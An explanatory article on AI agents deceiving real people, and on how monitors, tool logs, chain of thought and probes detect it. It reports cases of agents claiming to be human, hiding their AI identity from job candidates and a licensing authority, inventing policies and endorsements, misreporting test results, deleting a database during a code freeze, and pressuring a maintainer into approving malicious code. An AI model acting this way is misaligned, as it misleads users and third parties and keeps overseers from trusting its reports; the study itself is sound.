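# Deception of real people by AI agents, and how it is detected and reported

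## What counts as deception by an AI agent, and how it can be observed

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code, over many steps and with little human direction. While a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent told to sell a firm's old stock might look for buyers, write to them, haggle and update the accounts before anybody checks its work. Today's agents mostly run on large language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text and can state false things as fluently as true ones. Since 2025, agents have told people that they were human and have reported results that did not exist. During a government test in July 2026, with some safeguards switched off, one agent invented several people to press a software maintainer into approving malicious code. Calling any of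 this deception requires some account of what information the agent had and why it wrote what it did, in addition to a false statement.

Up to four parties have a stake in that. The developer is the company that trained the model. The operator sets the agent up and gives it its task. The user chooses to deal with the agent. Someone who runs an agent on a laptop at home is both operator and user. A third party is anyone the agent affects who never chose to use it. In its announcement of Claude's constitution, the document on how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic names three "principals": Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its models, and the end users. The software maintainer in the July test was none of these principals. Someone in that position has given the agent no instructions and may not know that a machine is writing.

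### Four things that look alike

Suppose a furniture shop runs an agent that answers customers' emails. A customer asks about an order, and the agent replies that the table will arrive on Tuesday, but it doesn't arrive that day.

In the simplest case, someone at the warehouse typed the wrong date into the stock record and the agent copied it. This is an error, not deception, because the agent passed on the best information it had.

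In another version, the stock record has no date. The agent writes that the driver confirmed Tuesday by phone, though no driver called. This is fabrication, which means stating invented facts, people or results as real, whether or not anyone can show deception. A language model can produce such a sentence simply because delivery emails tend to contain similar ones.

An AI agent may give a customer the correct delivery date but sign the message "Emma, customer care" when no Emma works there, because the operator wrote that name into its instructions. This persona may well leave the customer with a false belief, but the operator chose it and is responsible for it. Developers can limit such instructions. The commentary *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a rule that forbids Claude to deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, even while it plays a persona with another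 name.

In the last case, the stock record shows a date in March, and the agent has instructions to keep cancellations down. The agent opens the record, then writes "Tuesday". The word "deception" fits this case best because the agent had the correct date and gave a false one that served its task.

Fabrication is hard to separate from deception. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents on tasks under realistic constraints and found them guessing, simulating, concealing and even fabricating documents. The paper calls all of this deception. Concealing a failed step clearly qualifies, because the agent could see that the step had failed. A guess that the agent presents as a finding is harder to classify. The paper also found that strict output formats made the behaviour markedly more frequent, which fits a trained habit of filling in blanks at least as well as a plan to mislead.

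### Definitions with intent and without it

Philosophers usually tie deception to intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition, which is intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Causing a false belief by accident is misleading but not deceptive. Deception also requires success, so an agent whose forged invoice fools nobody has only attempted to deceive.

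Under this definition, a person can deceive without lying or even using words, for example by wearing a wedding ring while unmarried, by keeping silent, or by making a true statement that implies something false. Research on language models has mostly neglected these forms. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks (standard test sets) and found that all of them test for false content, nine test for omission, and three touch on statements that are true but misleading. Published rates of AI deception are therefore mostly rates of false statements.

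The traditional definition of deception requires the deceiver to believe that the claim is false. The philosopher Thomas Carson's version relaxes this requirement to not believing that the claim is true. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. He has deceived her under Carson's definition but not under the traditional one. The difference matters for AI agents, because an agent that reports "all tests passed" without having run any is in roughly Michael's position. Whether its report counts as deception or only as fabrication depends on which definition is used and, under either, on whether the agent can intend anything.

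That last condition is hard to apply to software. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a formal version that specifies belief and intent in terms of behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. Roughly, it intends an outcome if it would be willing to act differently were that outcome certain to happen anyway. It deceives a target if it intentionally causes the target's decision, the target holds a false belief, and the agent does not share that belief.

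Their example is a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. It knows its type and either defends or retreats. An opponent sees only that move and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller scores 2 for escaping attack and 1 for making the move that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. A weak signaller that retreats is attacked and scores 1. If it defends, it looks strong, avoids attack and scores 2, so it defends. If the opponent were certain never to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and score 3. It therefore bluffs in order to prevent the attack, which is what intent means here. Nobody can write down a real agent's payoffs this way, but one can still ask whether it would have made a false statement if the statement had gained it nothing.

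Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. This definition does not require intent. They argue that deception can cause harm even while it remains controversial whether AI systems have beliefs or goals. They answer the objection that a language model only plays roles by arguing that a system can then learn to play deceptive roles, which is no less of a problem. One of their examples is Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. After its infrastructure had gone down for ten minutes, Cicero told a human player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

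A definition of this kind needs a way to exclude ordinary mistakes. A later survey, also called *AI Deception* (2025), by a team led from Peking University, proposes three observable signs that a false output has become a strategy: it becomes more likely as the system gains more from it, it recurs in similar situations, and it measurably changes what the receiver believes and does in a way that benefits the system. An invented reference that happens to please one user does not meet these criteria.

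Behavioural definitions of deception cover a wide range of cases. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of the stick insect, whose body misleads predators without any decision by the insect. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden, may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player who bluffs does so because of what the opponent will think, and would act differently against a different opponent. Smith and his co-authors, all at Google DeepMind, want to reserve the term "strategic deception" for cases like the poker player's. They make this distinction because developers can measure a habit such as flattery and train it down, whereas a system that deceives strategically might undermine the measurement.

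The narrow definition is probably the right one for a developer who wants to build a detector, but it is too demanding for someone investigating a single incident. The behavioural definition does not suit that investigator either, because "systematically" implies a pattern, which one incident cannot establish. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) offers a definition closer to what an investigator can use, under which an algorithm deceives when it leads someone to accept a falsehood on which it does not itself operate. In terms of evidence, an agent deceives when it produces a false belief in someone and the record suggests that it had the correct information. The shop's agent with the March date meets that standard, but the agent with the wrongly typed date does not.

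### What the evidence can show

Shi and colleagues point out that a false output alone does not show what caused it. The same sentence can come from a training habit, the pursuit of a goal, or a mixture of the two. Before calling an output strategic, they ask for evidence that the system pursued an objective, represented misleading the recipient as a way to advance that objective, and selected the output for that reason.

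Checking an agent's outputs against the facts can show only that a statement was false. Comparing its outputs under different incentives can help distinguish deception from ignorance, because a simple gap in knowledge should cause errors whatever the incentive. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of 1,532 test cases across 28 professional scenarios, pairs a neutral version of each task with one that adds an inducement such as pressure or opportunity. Across nine leading models, the inducements raised the rate of deception, even in models that rarely deceived in the neutral version.

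Tool logs, which record what an agent opened, ran and sent, are the best evidence in most individual cases. They can show that the shop's agent read the March date before it wrote "Tuesday", or that an agent never ran the tests it reported on. Smith and colleagues argue that the most convincing sign of deceptive intent is an action that contradicts what the actor asserts. A model that only chats takes no such actions, so investigators can only compare its statements with each other. The operator's instructions belong with the logs, because without them nobody can tell whether the operator ordered a persona or the agent made it up.

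Many models also write out their reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought, before they answer or act. If it plainly states an intent to mislead, that usually settles whether the model was being deceptive. The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence of honesty, because the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer. Smith and colleagues judged in late 2025 that the most sophisticated deception they knew of still relied on written reasoning, but they warned that more capable models might deceive without it.

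Investigators can also question the agent afterwards, but this is of limited help. A model that has lied may keep lying when questioned, and what a model treats as true changes with its instructions. Smith and colleagues told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to convince it otherwise. They think the instruction changed what the model believed about itself, which would make "I am Qwen" false but not a lie. By contrast, in scenarios from MASK, an honesty benchmark, telling Gemini once that it could stop roleplaying almost always brought it back to its real identity.

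Researchers also look for deception in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell honest cases from deceptive ones using those numbers. This method would be valuable when the model's visible behaviour shows no sign of deception. But training and checking a probe requires correctly labelled examples, and Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks clear examples of strategic deception. Different instances of deception may also leave different internal traces.

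### Transcripts and monitors

Most of this evidence is in the transcript, the full record of an agent's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs in one run. Long runs produce more text than people can comfortably read, so operators and developers use monitors. A monitor is a person, a fixed rule or another AI model that reads an agent's activity and flags what looks suspect. Its usefulness depends on the share of its flags that are correct (precision) and the share of real cases it flags (recall).

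A monitor's timing matters as much as its accuracy, because only a live monitor can block an action or stop the agent during the run. A monitor that reviews the finished record has more time and context, but by then any message to a third party has already been sent. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the July 2026 test, had no monitor built to watch the agents as they worked. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the behaviour began on 25 July, and general security monitoring picked up unusual network traffic on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, then reviewed the transcripts using automated scanning and expert reading. AISI now plans live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside an agent's remit.

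### Why a test and a product are different evidence

Testers often remove safeguards that are present in the version customers use, because they want to learn the most a model can do. AISI gave its agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It says the models are not commercially available in that configuration. Such a test shows that a behaviour is possible under those conditions, but not how often it happens in ordinary use, which AISI says it cannot yet estimate.

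Models may also recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether various prompts looked like ones they would meet in real deployment. Most of the models rated most of the MASK scenarios far less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked to guess the job of the person behind a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often guessed an AI safety researcher. In one scenario, it played a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and the President questioned it about a security breach. The model wrote stage directions between the lines of its denial. Its response reads like fiction, so counting it as deception seems wrong. The researchers concede that their questions may themselves have prompted some of the suspicion.

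Tests can overstate or understate how much a model deceives. A model that thinks a scenario is fictional may deceive more freely than it would with a real customer, and one that notices it is being tested may behave better than usual. Cases from products mostly avoid this problem because the customers and their losses are real. But the logs are often partial or private, nobody controlled the conditions, and outsiders can seldom rerun a case with one detail changed.

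The July 2026 test is hard to classify because the conditions were artificial but the agent's messages went to real people. AISI also could not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario.

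## Systems that told people they were human: a shopkeeper, a support agent and a companion

False claims to be human should be easy to judge against the definitions, because an AI system asked whether it is human has only one right answer, and a wrong answer can't be the result of a data-entry error. Even so, three cases from 2025 have surprisingly little in common. The AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's office was an experiment, and its customers worked for the company that ran it. The support bot at Cursor, a code editor, and a companion chatbot at Meta were products, and the people who believed them were ordinary customers. Only the shopkeeper was an agent in the full sense, with tools and weeks of work to do, while the other two systems answered messages.

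### The shopkeeper in the blue blazer

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The model, which the staff nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web, kept notes and talked to customers over Slack, an office messaging service. Its email tool could not send real email. Andon Labs restocked the fridge and, without telling the agent, played the wholesalers.

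On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it wrote that it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home address in *The Simpsons*, to sign the original contract. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

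Employees replied that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. In its notes, it recorded a meeting with that team that never took place. According to the notes, someone at the meeting explained that Anthropic had modified Claudius to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. Claudius passed this explanation on to the staff and went back to running the shop.

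The episode is better described as fabrication than deception, and the cause was probably confusion, so far as anyone can tell from outside. Claudius had the correct information about itself from the first day, because its instructions included the words "You are a digital agent". But deception also requires that someone ends up with a false belief, and nobody at Anthropic seems to have believed that a man in a blazer would appear. The invented meeting appears both in Claudius's private notes and in what it told the staff, and a person who lies to colleagues doesn't usually write the same lie in a diary. The claim to be human didn't help it sell anything either.

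Another fabrication from the same month could have done more harm. For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into a made-up account on Venmo, a payment app. The instruction looked normal, so customers had less reason to doubt it than the claim about the blazer.

Anthropic says it does not know what caused the episode or how the agent recovered. It mentions that parts of the setup had misled the agent, whose instructions said it was using email when it was actually using Slack, and that models become unpredictable over long runs. Both seem to me plausible contributing causes, but only because nothing rules them out. Anthropic reports no attempt to rerun the episode with one detail changed.

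### Later shops, with clearer motives

Andon Labs kept running vending agents, with more supervision. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) said that staff could still check almost every customer conversation by hand, but could not keep up with the agents' reasoning, tool calls and messages to each other. The company therefore used other AI models to monitor the agents as they worked.

Anthropic published its second *Project Vend* report on 18 December 2025. The shop had moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, with software for tracking customers, a web browser and a view of what each item had cost. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Previously, it had just produced a low price and an optimistic date. The new quotes had higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. This is an easy defence against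 fabrication, because an agent that has to look up a date has less reason to invent one.

The second report describes no further claims to be human. It's hard to know how much the changes helped, because Anthropic replaced the model, the tools and the instructions together, and a single strange night in one month might never have recurred anyway. Anthropic had also added a second agent, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive. On some nights the two agents still drifted into hours of messages about "eternal transcendence" and congratulated each other on a business spanning four continents. Firmer instructions eventually stopped most of these exchanges.

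By then, most of the deception was by people trying to fool the agent. One employee convinced Claudius, with no evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the new chief executive. Claudius eventually announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job of chief executive. Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try to trick the system. *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), a machine-written summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, puts the losses from the office and newsroom trials at more than $1,000.

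In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a physical shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, managed by an agent called Luna that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The shop is an experiment, but it affects job applicants who never agreed to take part in one. Luna advertised for staff on job sites and invited 20 candidates to phone interviews. Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) that the agent did not always tell candidates it was an AI, and in some cases chose not to. Luna told an Andon Labs employee that saying so at the start "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants."

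Leib (2026), in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, quotes a milder version from Andon Labs' website, in which Luna disclosed what it was "when directly asked, but didn't always lead with it." The two accounts are compatible. If any candidate did take the voice for a person's, together they describe deception by silence, which few of the benchmarks surveyed by Shi and colleagues test for.

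Unlike Claudius, Luna showed no sign of confusion. When a reporter from Sherwood News phoned, it introduced itself as "the AI owner of Andon Market". It also explained that it had not disclosed that it was an AI because of the effect on candidates. Taken at face value, this answer meets the formal test of intent described earlier, since it implies that Luna would have been open about itself if good applicants had been certain to stay. But Luna gave this explanation afterwards, and a model may compose an account of its motives on the spot.

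Luna's sister agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. Observer reports that Mona posed as an Andon Labs employee when it applied for an alcohol licence, because it believed officials would give priority to a human over an AI. It made a false statement to a public authority to gain an advantage, and it evidently had the correct information. Of all the incidents in these shops, this one most deserves to be called deception, or at least attempted deception, since Observer does not say whether the officials believed it. The account comes from Andon Labs, without a transcript, so an outsider cannot check exactly what Mona wrote or whether its instructions encouraged the impersonation.

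Much of what else went wrong at the café was error rather than deception. For example, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) repeats Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Still, it is uncomfortable to go from a confused shopkeeper in 2025 to an agent in 2026 with a stated motive for hiding that it was an AI, though the comparison rests on a handful of anecdotes from different setups.

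Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs itself employs the San Francisco shop's workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. But the agent, Luna, can still dismiss them. In August 2026 it fired an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, someone first had to remind Luna of the attendance policy it had written. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs announced the following month that it was opening up its platform. Other operators may watch their agents less closely.

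### "Sam" from Cursor support

Cursor, made by the company Anysphere, helps programmers write code with AI. In April 2025, some users found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them emailed customer support and soon received an AI-written reply from "Sam." The reply, quoted in eWeek, said that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature." Fortune reported that week that the reply also called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new policy, but Cursor had no such policy.

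The user posted Sam's answer on Reddit, where other customers read it as an official announcement. Many programmers switch between machines all day, so some said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, wrote on Reddit that the policy did not exist. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, relaying a report from The Register, adds that he apologised and traced the logouts to a bug in how the software handled sessions. Truell also said that Cursor would label AI-written answers in its support email. It is unclear how many customers left, and AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, describes the cancellations only as reported.

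Sam's email produced two false beliefs, which had different sources. The support bot made up the policy. The logouts were caused by a bug, and nothing suggests that the bot had any information about the bug. When asked why the logouts were happening, it gave the kind of reason that software companies give. This is similar to the case of Michael and his bridge. Carson's definition might count it as deception if a support bot can intend anything, but a standard that requires evidence that the bot had the correct information does not.

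Anysphere probably chose the name as a persona for the bot. Operators routinely give support software a first name, and a bot that consistently answers customers under the same one is presumably following its instructions. A persona assigned by the operator often does no harm, but this one made the fabrication much easier to believe, because the customer had no reason to suspect that the author of the email might be making things up. If the same text had arrived under the heading "automated reply", I suspect somebody would have checked with the company before announcing the policy publicly.

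Labelling the emails tells customers that Sam is a bot. This gives them a reason to doubt an invented policy, but it doesn't stop the bot from inventing another one. The correction depended on luck, because the user happened to post the answer where thousands of other customers, and then a founder, could see it. If a customer had believed Sam and bought a second subscription without complaining, the press would not have reported it.

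### Big sis Billie

The worst outcome came from Big sis Billie, a Meta chatbot on Facebook Messenger with few or no tools. Thongbue Wongbandue was 76 and lived in Piscataway, New Jersey. He had suffered a stroke in 2017, and by early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion, so his wife had booked him a dementia screening. On the evening of 25 March he set off with a suitcase to catch a train to New York, where he expected to meet Billie, whom he believed to be a young woman. He fell near a car park on the way, injured his head and neck, and died on 28 March.

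His family found the messages on his phone the day after the fall and later gave the transcript to Reuters, which published its account on 14 August 2025. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes a conversation of only about a thousand words. Wongbandue's first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typo, and the bot's replies were flirtatious from then on. He told it, in often garbled sentences, that he had had a stroke and was confused. When the bot said it had feelings for him, he tried to slow things down and suggested that they meet first. The bot proposed a visit that weekend.

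Wongbandue then asked the bot repeatedly whether it was real. "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" it answered. When he asked where it lived, it gave him a street address in New York, an apartment number and a door code.

Meta had written the character itself, whereas users create most of the chatbots on its platforms. In 2023 it launched "Billie", an older-sister figure with the face of the television personality Kendall Jenner. It withdrew that version within a year but kept a variant under the new name, with a different face and the same opening line. Horwitz also obtained Meta's internal rules for what its chatbots may say, which run to more than 200 pages. They allowed romantic roleplay with adults and, until Reuters asked about it, with children. They did not require bots to give accurate information, and they did not restrict bots from telling users that they were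 real people or from proposing to meet. These were general standards, and Horwitz quotes no instruction for Billie in particular to claim to be human, so the evidence shows that Meta allowed the behaviour but not that it ordered it.

Meta would not comment on the death or explain why it let chatbots say they were real. It told Reuters that the chatbot was not Jenner and did not claim to be her, though nobody in the family had suggested otherwise. A spokesman, Andy Stone, confirmed that the rules were authentic, called the passages on children erroneous and said the company had removed them. When the article was published, Meta had not changed the provisions on false information or on romantic roleplay with adults. Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter tried the bots again. They still suggested meetings unprompted and gave assurances that they were real, and Billie proposed a date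 at a real rooftop bar.

A line at the top of the chat stated that AI had generated the messages, and "AI" appeared in small type under Billie's name. But the bot's first few texts pushed the line off the screen, and next to the profile picture was a blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic. I don't think the labels excuse the product, even though they were there before the conversation started, because Wongbandue asked his direct question out of doubt and the bot's answer removed that doubt. His daughter Julie told Reuters that without that answer he would probably not have believed a woman was waiting for him.

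The sister character was a persona the model was instructed to play, and the model made up the address, apparently to fit the story. The claim to be real comes closest to deception, and it certainly produced a false belief. It is harder to establish whether the model had the correct information at that moment, because the transcript contains messages and no reasoning. Smith and colleagues' experiment with Gemini and Qwen suggests that the persona may have affected this. Even if that excuses the model, it doesn't excuse Meta, which had the correct information throughout and could have forbidden the answer. Anthropic's rule against denying being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know covers this exchange.

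The OECD's database entry on the case, *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), calls the behaviour deceptive and manipulative, while the AI Incident Database codes the intent as "Unintentional". The two labels are compatible, because a product can deceive someone without anyone having planned the consequences. "Unintentional" refers to whether the harm was an expected result of pursuing some goal, and nobody has suggested that Meta or its model was trying to get the man killed.

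### Laws that require an AI to identify itself

A duty to disclose addresses only the false belief that a human is there. It would not have addressed Cursor's made-up policy or the door code in New York. Disclosure law has changed a good deal since these cases, none of which happened under the rules that now apply in the European Union and California.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are clearly informed they are dealing with an AI, no later than the first interaction. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, given the context. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name. For a support bot, that is often the operator, which may have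 licensed the underlying model from someone else. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

Of the three systems, today's rules apply most clearly to Sam. A customer who receives an email signed with a first name has no obvious reason to suspect a machine, so Anysphere would now have to give its European customers the label it introduced only after the uproar. The rules would hardly have affected Claudius, because the staff knew they were buying snacks from a language model.

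Billie is a harder case. Meta could point to the line at the top of the chat, which was there at the first interaction. A regulator could answer that a notice is not clear if it scrolls away after a few messages and the bot then contradicts it. Under the act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, providers should also take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is meant to interact with them too. But Article 50 does not explicitly ban a system from denying that it is an AI later in the conversation, and Billie's later denial was what mattered to Wongbandue.

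California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that respond like humans and can sustain a relationship with a user over repeated conversations. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking they were talking to a human, the operator must display a clear and conspicuous notice that the chatbot is artificial. The operator must also remind users it knows to be minors of this at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

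Of the three systems, only Billie is the kind this law covers, because the law exempts bots used only for customer service or for a business's own operations. It still might not have helped Wongbandue, because it protects users in California and he lived in New Jersey. The law also uses a reasonable-person test, and Meta could argue that a reasonable person would have noticed the letters "AI" under the name. That test is least suited to users with failing cognition, like Wongbandue, who most need the notice.

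Other states use different triggers for disclosure. Horwitz mentions laws in New York and Maine, and New York's requires bots to tell people they are not human at the start of a conversation and at least once every three hours. The fixed schedule avoids disputes over who counts as a reasonable person. But in a chat as short as Wongbandue's, it might have added nothing to the notice already there. A rule requiring bots to answer truthfully when asked whether they are human would have applied at the right moment.

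These laws don't clearly cover agents that deal with outsiders on a business's behalf. If Mona filed its licence application today, a lawyer would have to decide whether an official who reads a form is "interacting directly" with the agent that filled it in. Luna's phone interviews were conversations between a machine and people who may not have realised it, but they took place in San Francisco, and California's companion law exempts them as business operations. An older California law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity, but only where the purpose is to deceive them in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. That excludes a phone call about a job.

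## Agents that invented facts and results: a deleted database and a batch of emails

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs from instructions in plain English. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. The agent deleted data and made false statements about his project, including whether he could recover that data. He knew he was dealing with an AI, so a notice saying so would have told him nothing new. In the AI Village, a public experiment, other agents emailed charities and journalists about endorsements that nobody had given. Lemkin said his agent had lied, while the reviewer of the Village's emails declined to use that word, although some of the evidence of lying is stronger there.

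### Replit's agent and the missing database

Lemkin was trying "vibe coding", in which a person describes the software and an AI writes it, and he posted about the project on X as he went. Gil reports in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that by the fourth day the agent had produced fake reports, invented people and begun to overwrite real database entries with fake ones. After about a week, Lemkin wrote that the agent "was lying and being deceptive all day", as quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). He said the agent was hiding bugs behind fake data and lying about a unit test, a small automatic check that one part of a program works. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, one report falsely stated that almost every system was working.

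Then the agent deleted the app's live database, even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant it was to change nothing. He announced the loss on 18 July. His company, SaaStr, put it at 1,206 executive records and about 1,200 company profiles. The agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore a database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. According to heise, the data were real but the app was a demo, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

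Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed part of this. Fortune (2025) quotes him as writing that the agent "deleted data from the production database", which he called unacceptable. He said backups existed. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that he also said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", which would explain the wrong advice. In the statements quoted by the press, he does not mention the invented people, the fake reports or the unit test. Those allegations rest on Lemkin's posts and screenshots, and The Stack, a technology news site, notes that he published neither his exact prompts nor the full sequence of events. Masad promised a postmortem, but Replit does not appear to have published one.

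The agent ran on Anthropic models. The Stack reports that it used both Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and heise says that Lemkin had apparently switched from Opus to Sonnet before the deletion. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page lists Replit as both developer and deployer, although Anthropic trained the models.

### Whether Replit's agent lied

The advice about the rollback was false, but there is little sign that the agent had the correct information. The Stack points out that Replit's public quick-start guide described rollbacks as covering database changes. That matters only if the agent had read the guide, and Masad's explanation suggests that it had no such documentation available. The false claim also didn't benefit the agent, since it made the damage look permanent. This is close to the case of Michael and his bridge, where someone answers confidently without checking. SaaStr's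 own article lists "AI Deception" as one complaint and the agent's missing documentation as the next. A log of what the agent read before it answered would show whether it had seen the correct information.

Lemkin also said that the agent hid the deletion. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a machine-written summary, claims that the agent fabricated data to cover up the error. But Gil puts the first fake entries several days before the deletion, which doesn't fit that account. Tom's Hardware quotes Lemkin asking the agent whether it had deleted the whole database without permission, and the agent said yes.

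The only remaining evidence for the alleged concealment is an earlier message, "the database appears empty", which did not mention the agent running any command. The agent later said it ran the command that deleted the data because it "panicked" on seeing an empty database. If it did see an empty database first, the message was an honest observation, but if the deletion came first, the agent left out the most important fact. Lemkin did not publish the times of the commands, which would show the order of events.

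The charge of deception could be strongest for the unit test. A coding agent that runs a test receives the result as text, so if the log shows a failure and the agent reported a pass, it had the correct result and stated the opposite. If the agent never ran the test, it fabricated the result. Lemkin's posts, as the press quotes them, don't make clear which happened.

In a video, Lemkin described a database of 4,000 fictional people. It is harder to judge whether these records were deceptive, because programmers often fill an unfinished app with dummy records, and an agent that has learned from their code will tend to do the same. The Register follows his description with his remark that he had told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this", which suggests the warnings were about fake data, but SaaStr links them to the code freeze. If they were about fake data, the agent disobeyed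 an order. Whether it also deceived him depends on how it described the records, since dummy records labelled as such would not mislead anyone.

The agent's confessions are very weak evidence of what caused its mistake. It called itself "lazy and deceptive" and admitted to a catastrophic error of judgement, but it was answering Lemkin, an angry customer who had asked it to account for itself and to score the severity of its actions out of 100. A language model will readily write an apology in that situation, whatever the cause. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin found lies or half-truths in an apology email he had asked the agent to write, so he had reason to distrust the confessions too.

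Replit's fixes address the bad advice as if it came from a lack of information. SaaStr reports that Replit gave the agent its internal documentation and separated the development database from the live one. Replit's help page *Data recovery* now explains how to recover each one. These changes should reduce false advice about backups, just as making Claudius look up delivery times made its quotes more realistic, but they would do little to stop an agent from reporting on a test that never ran.

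An agent can also destroy data without misreporting anything. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, that misread a routine task and caused a 30-hour outage at a rental-management platform. The summary does not mention any false statement by the agent.

Lemkin later used the word "lie" more loosely. He told Fortune that all AIs "lie" (quotation marks in the original) and that he should have challenged the agent's claims instead of relying on them.

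### About 300 emails from the AI Village

AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI systems can do, runs the AI Village. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, describes it in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The agents work towards a shared goal, each with its own virtual computer, and have a group chat, email and files that serve as memory. When the goal was to reduce global poverty, Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool that checks whether somebody is eligible for benefits, and all four Claude agents tried to interest charities in it. For a later goal, they made a daily puzzle and wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts.

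Tekofsky reviewed the results for AI Digest in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*. Over two weeks, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained factual errors, hallucinations or possibly lies. The review gives no exact share, and that description covers everything from a minor mistake to an invented customer. The agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anybody. AI Digest has since told the agents not to send unsolicited email.

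One charity, Heifer International, answered. Two of its representatives turned down the tool, writing separately to Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. In its chain of thought, Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged that they had "politely declined" but added that the reply "shows they read and reviewed our tool." It then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it, and called this "social proof".

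The claim grew from one email to the next. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, and later that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, though o3, an OpenAI model in the Village, had run that test. Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted the tool. Opus 4.1, which had correctly understood the rejection it received, eventually called the tool "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

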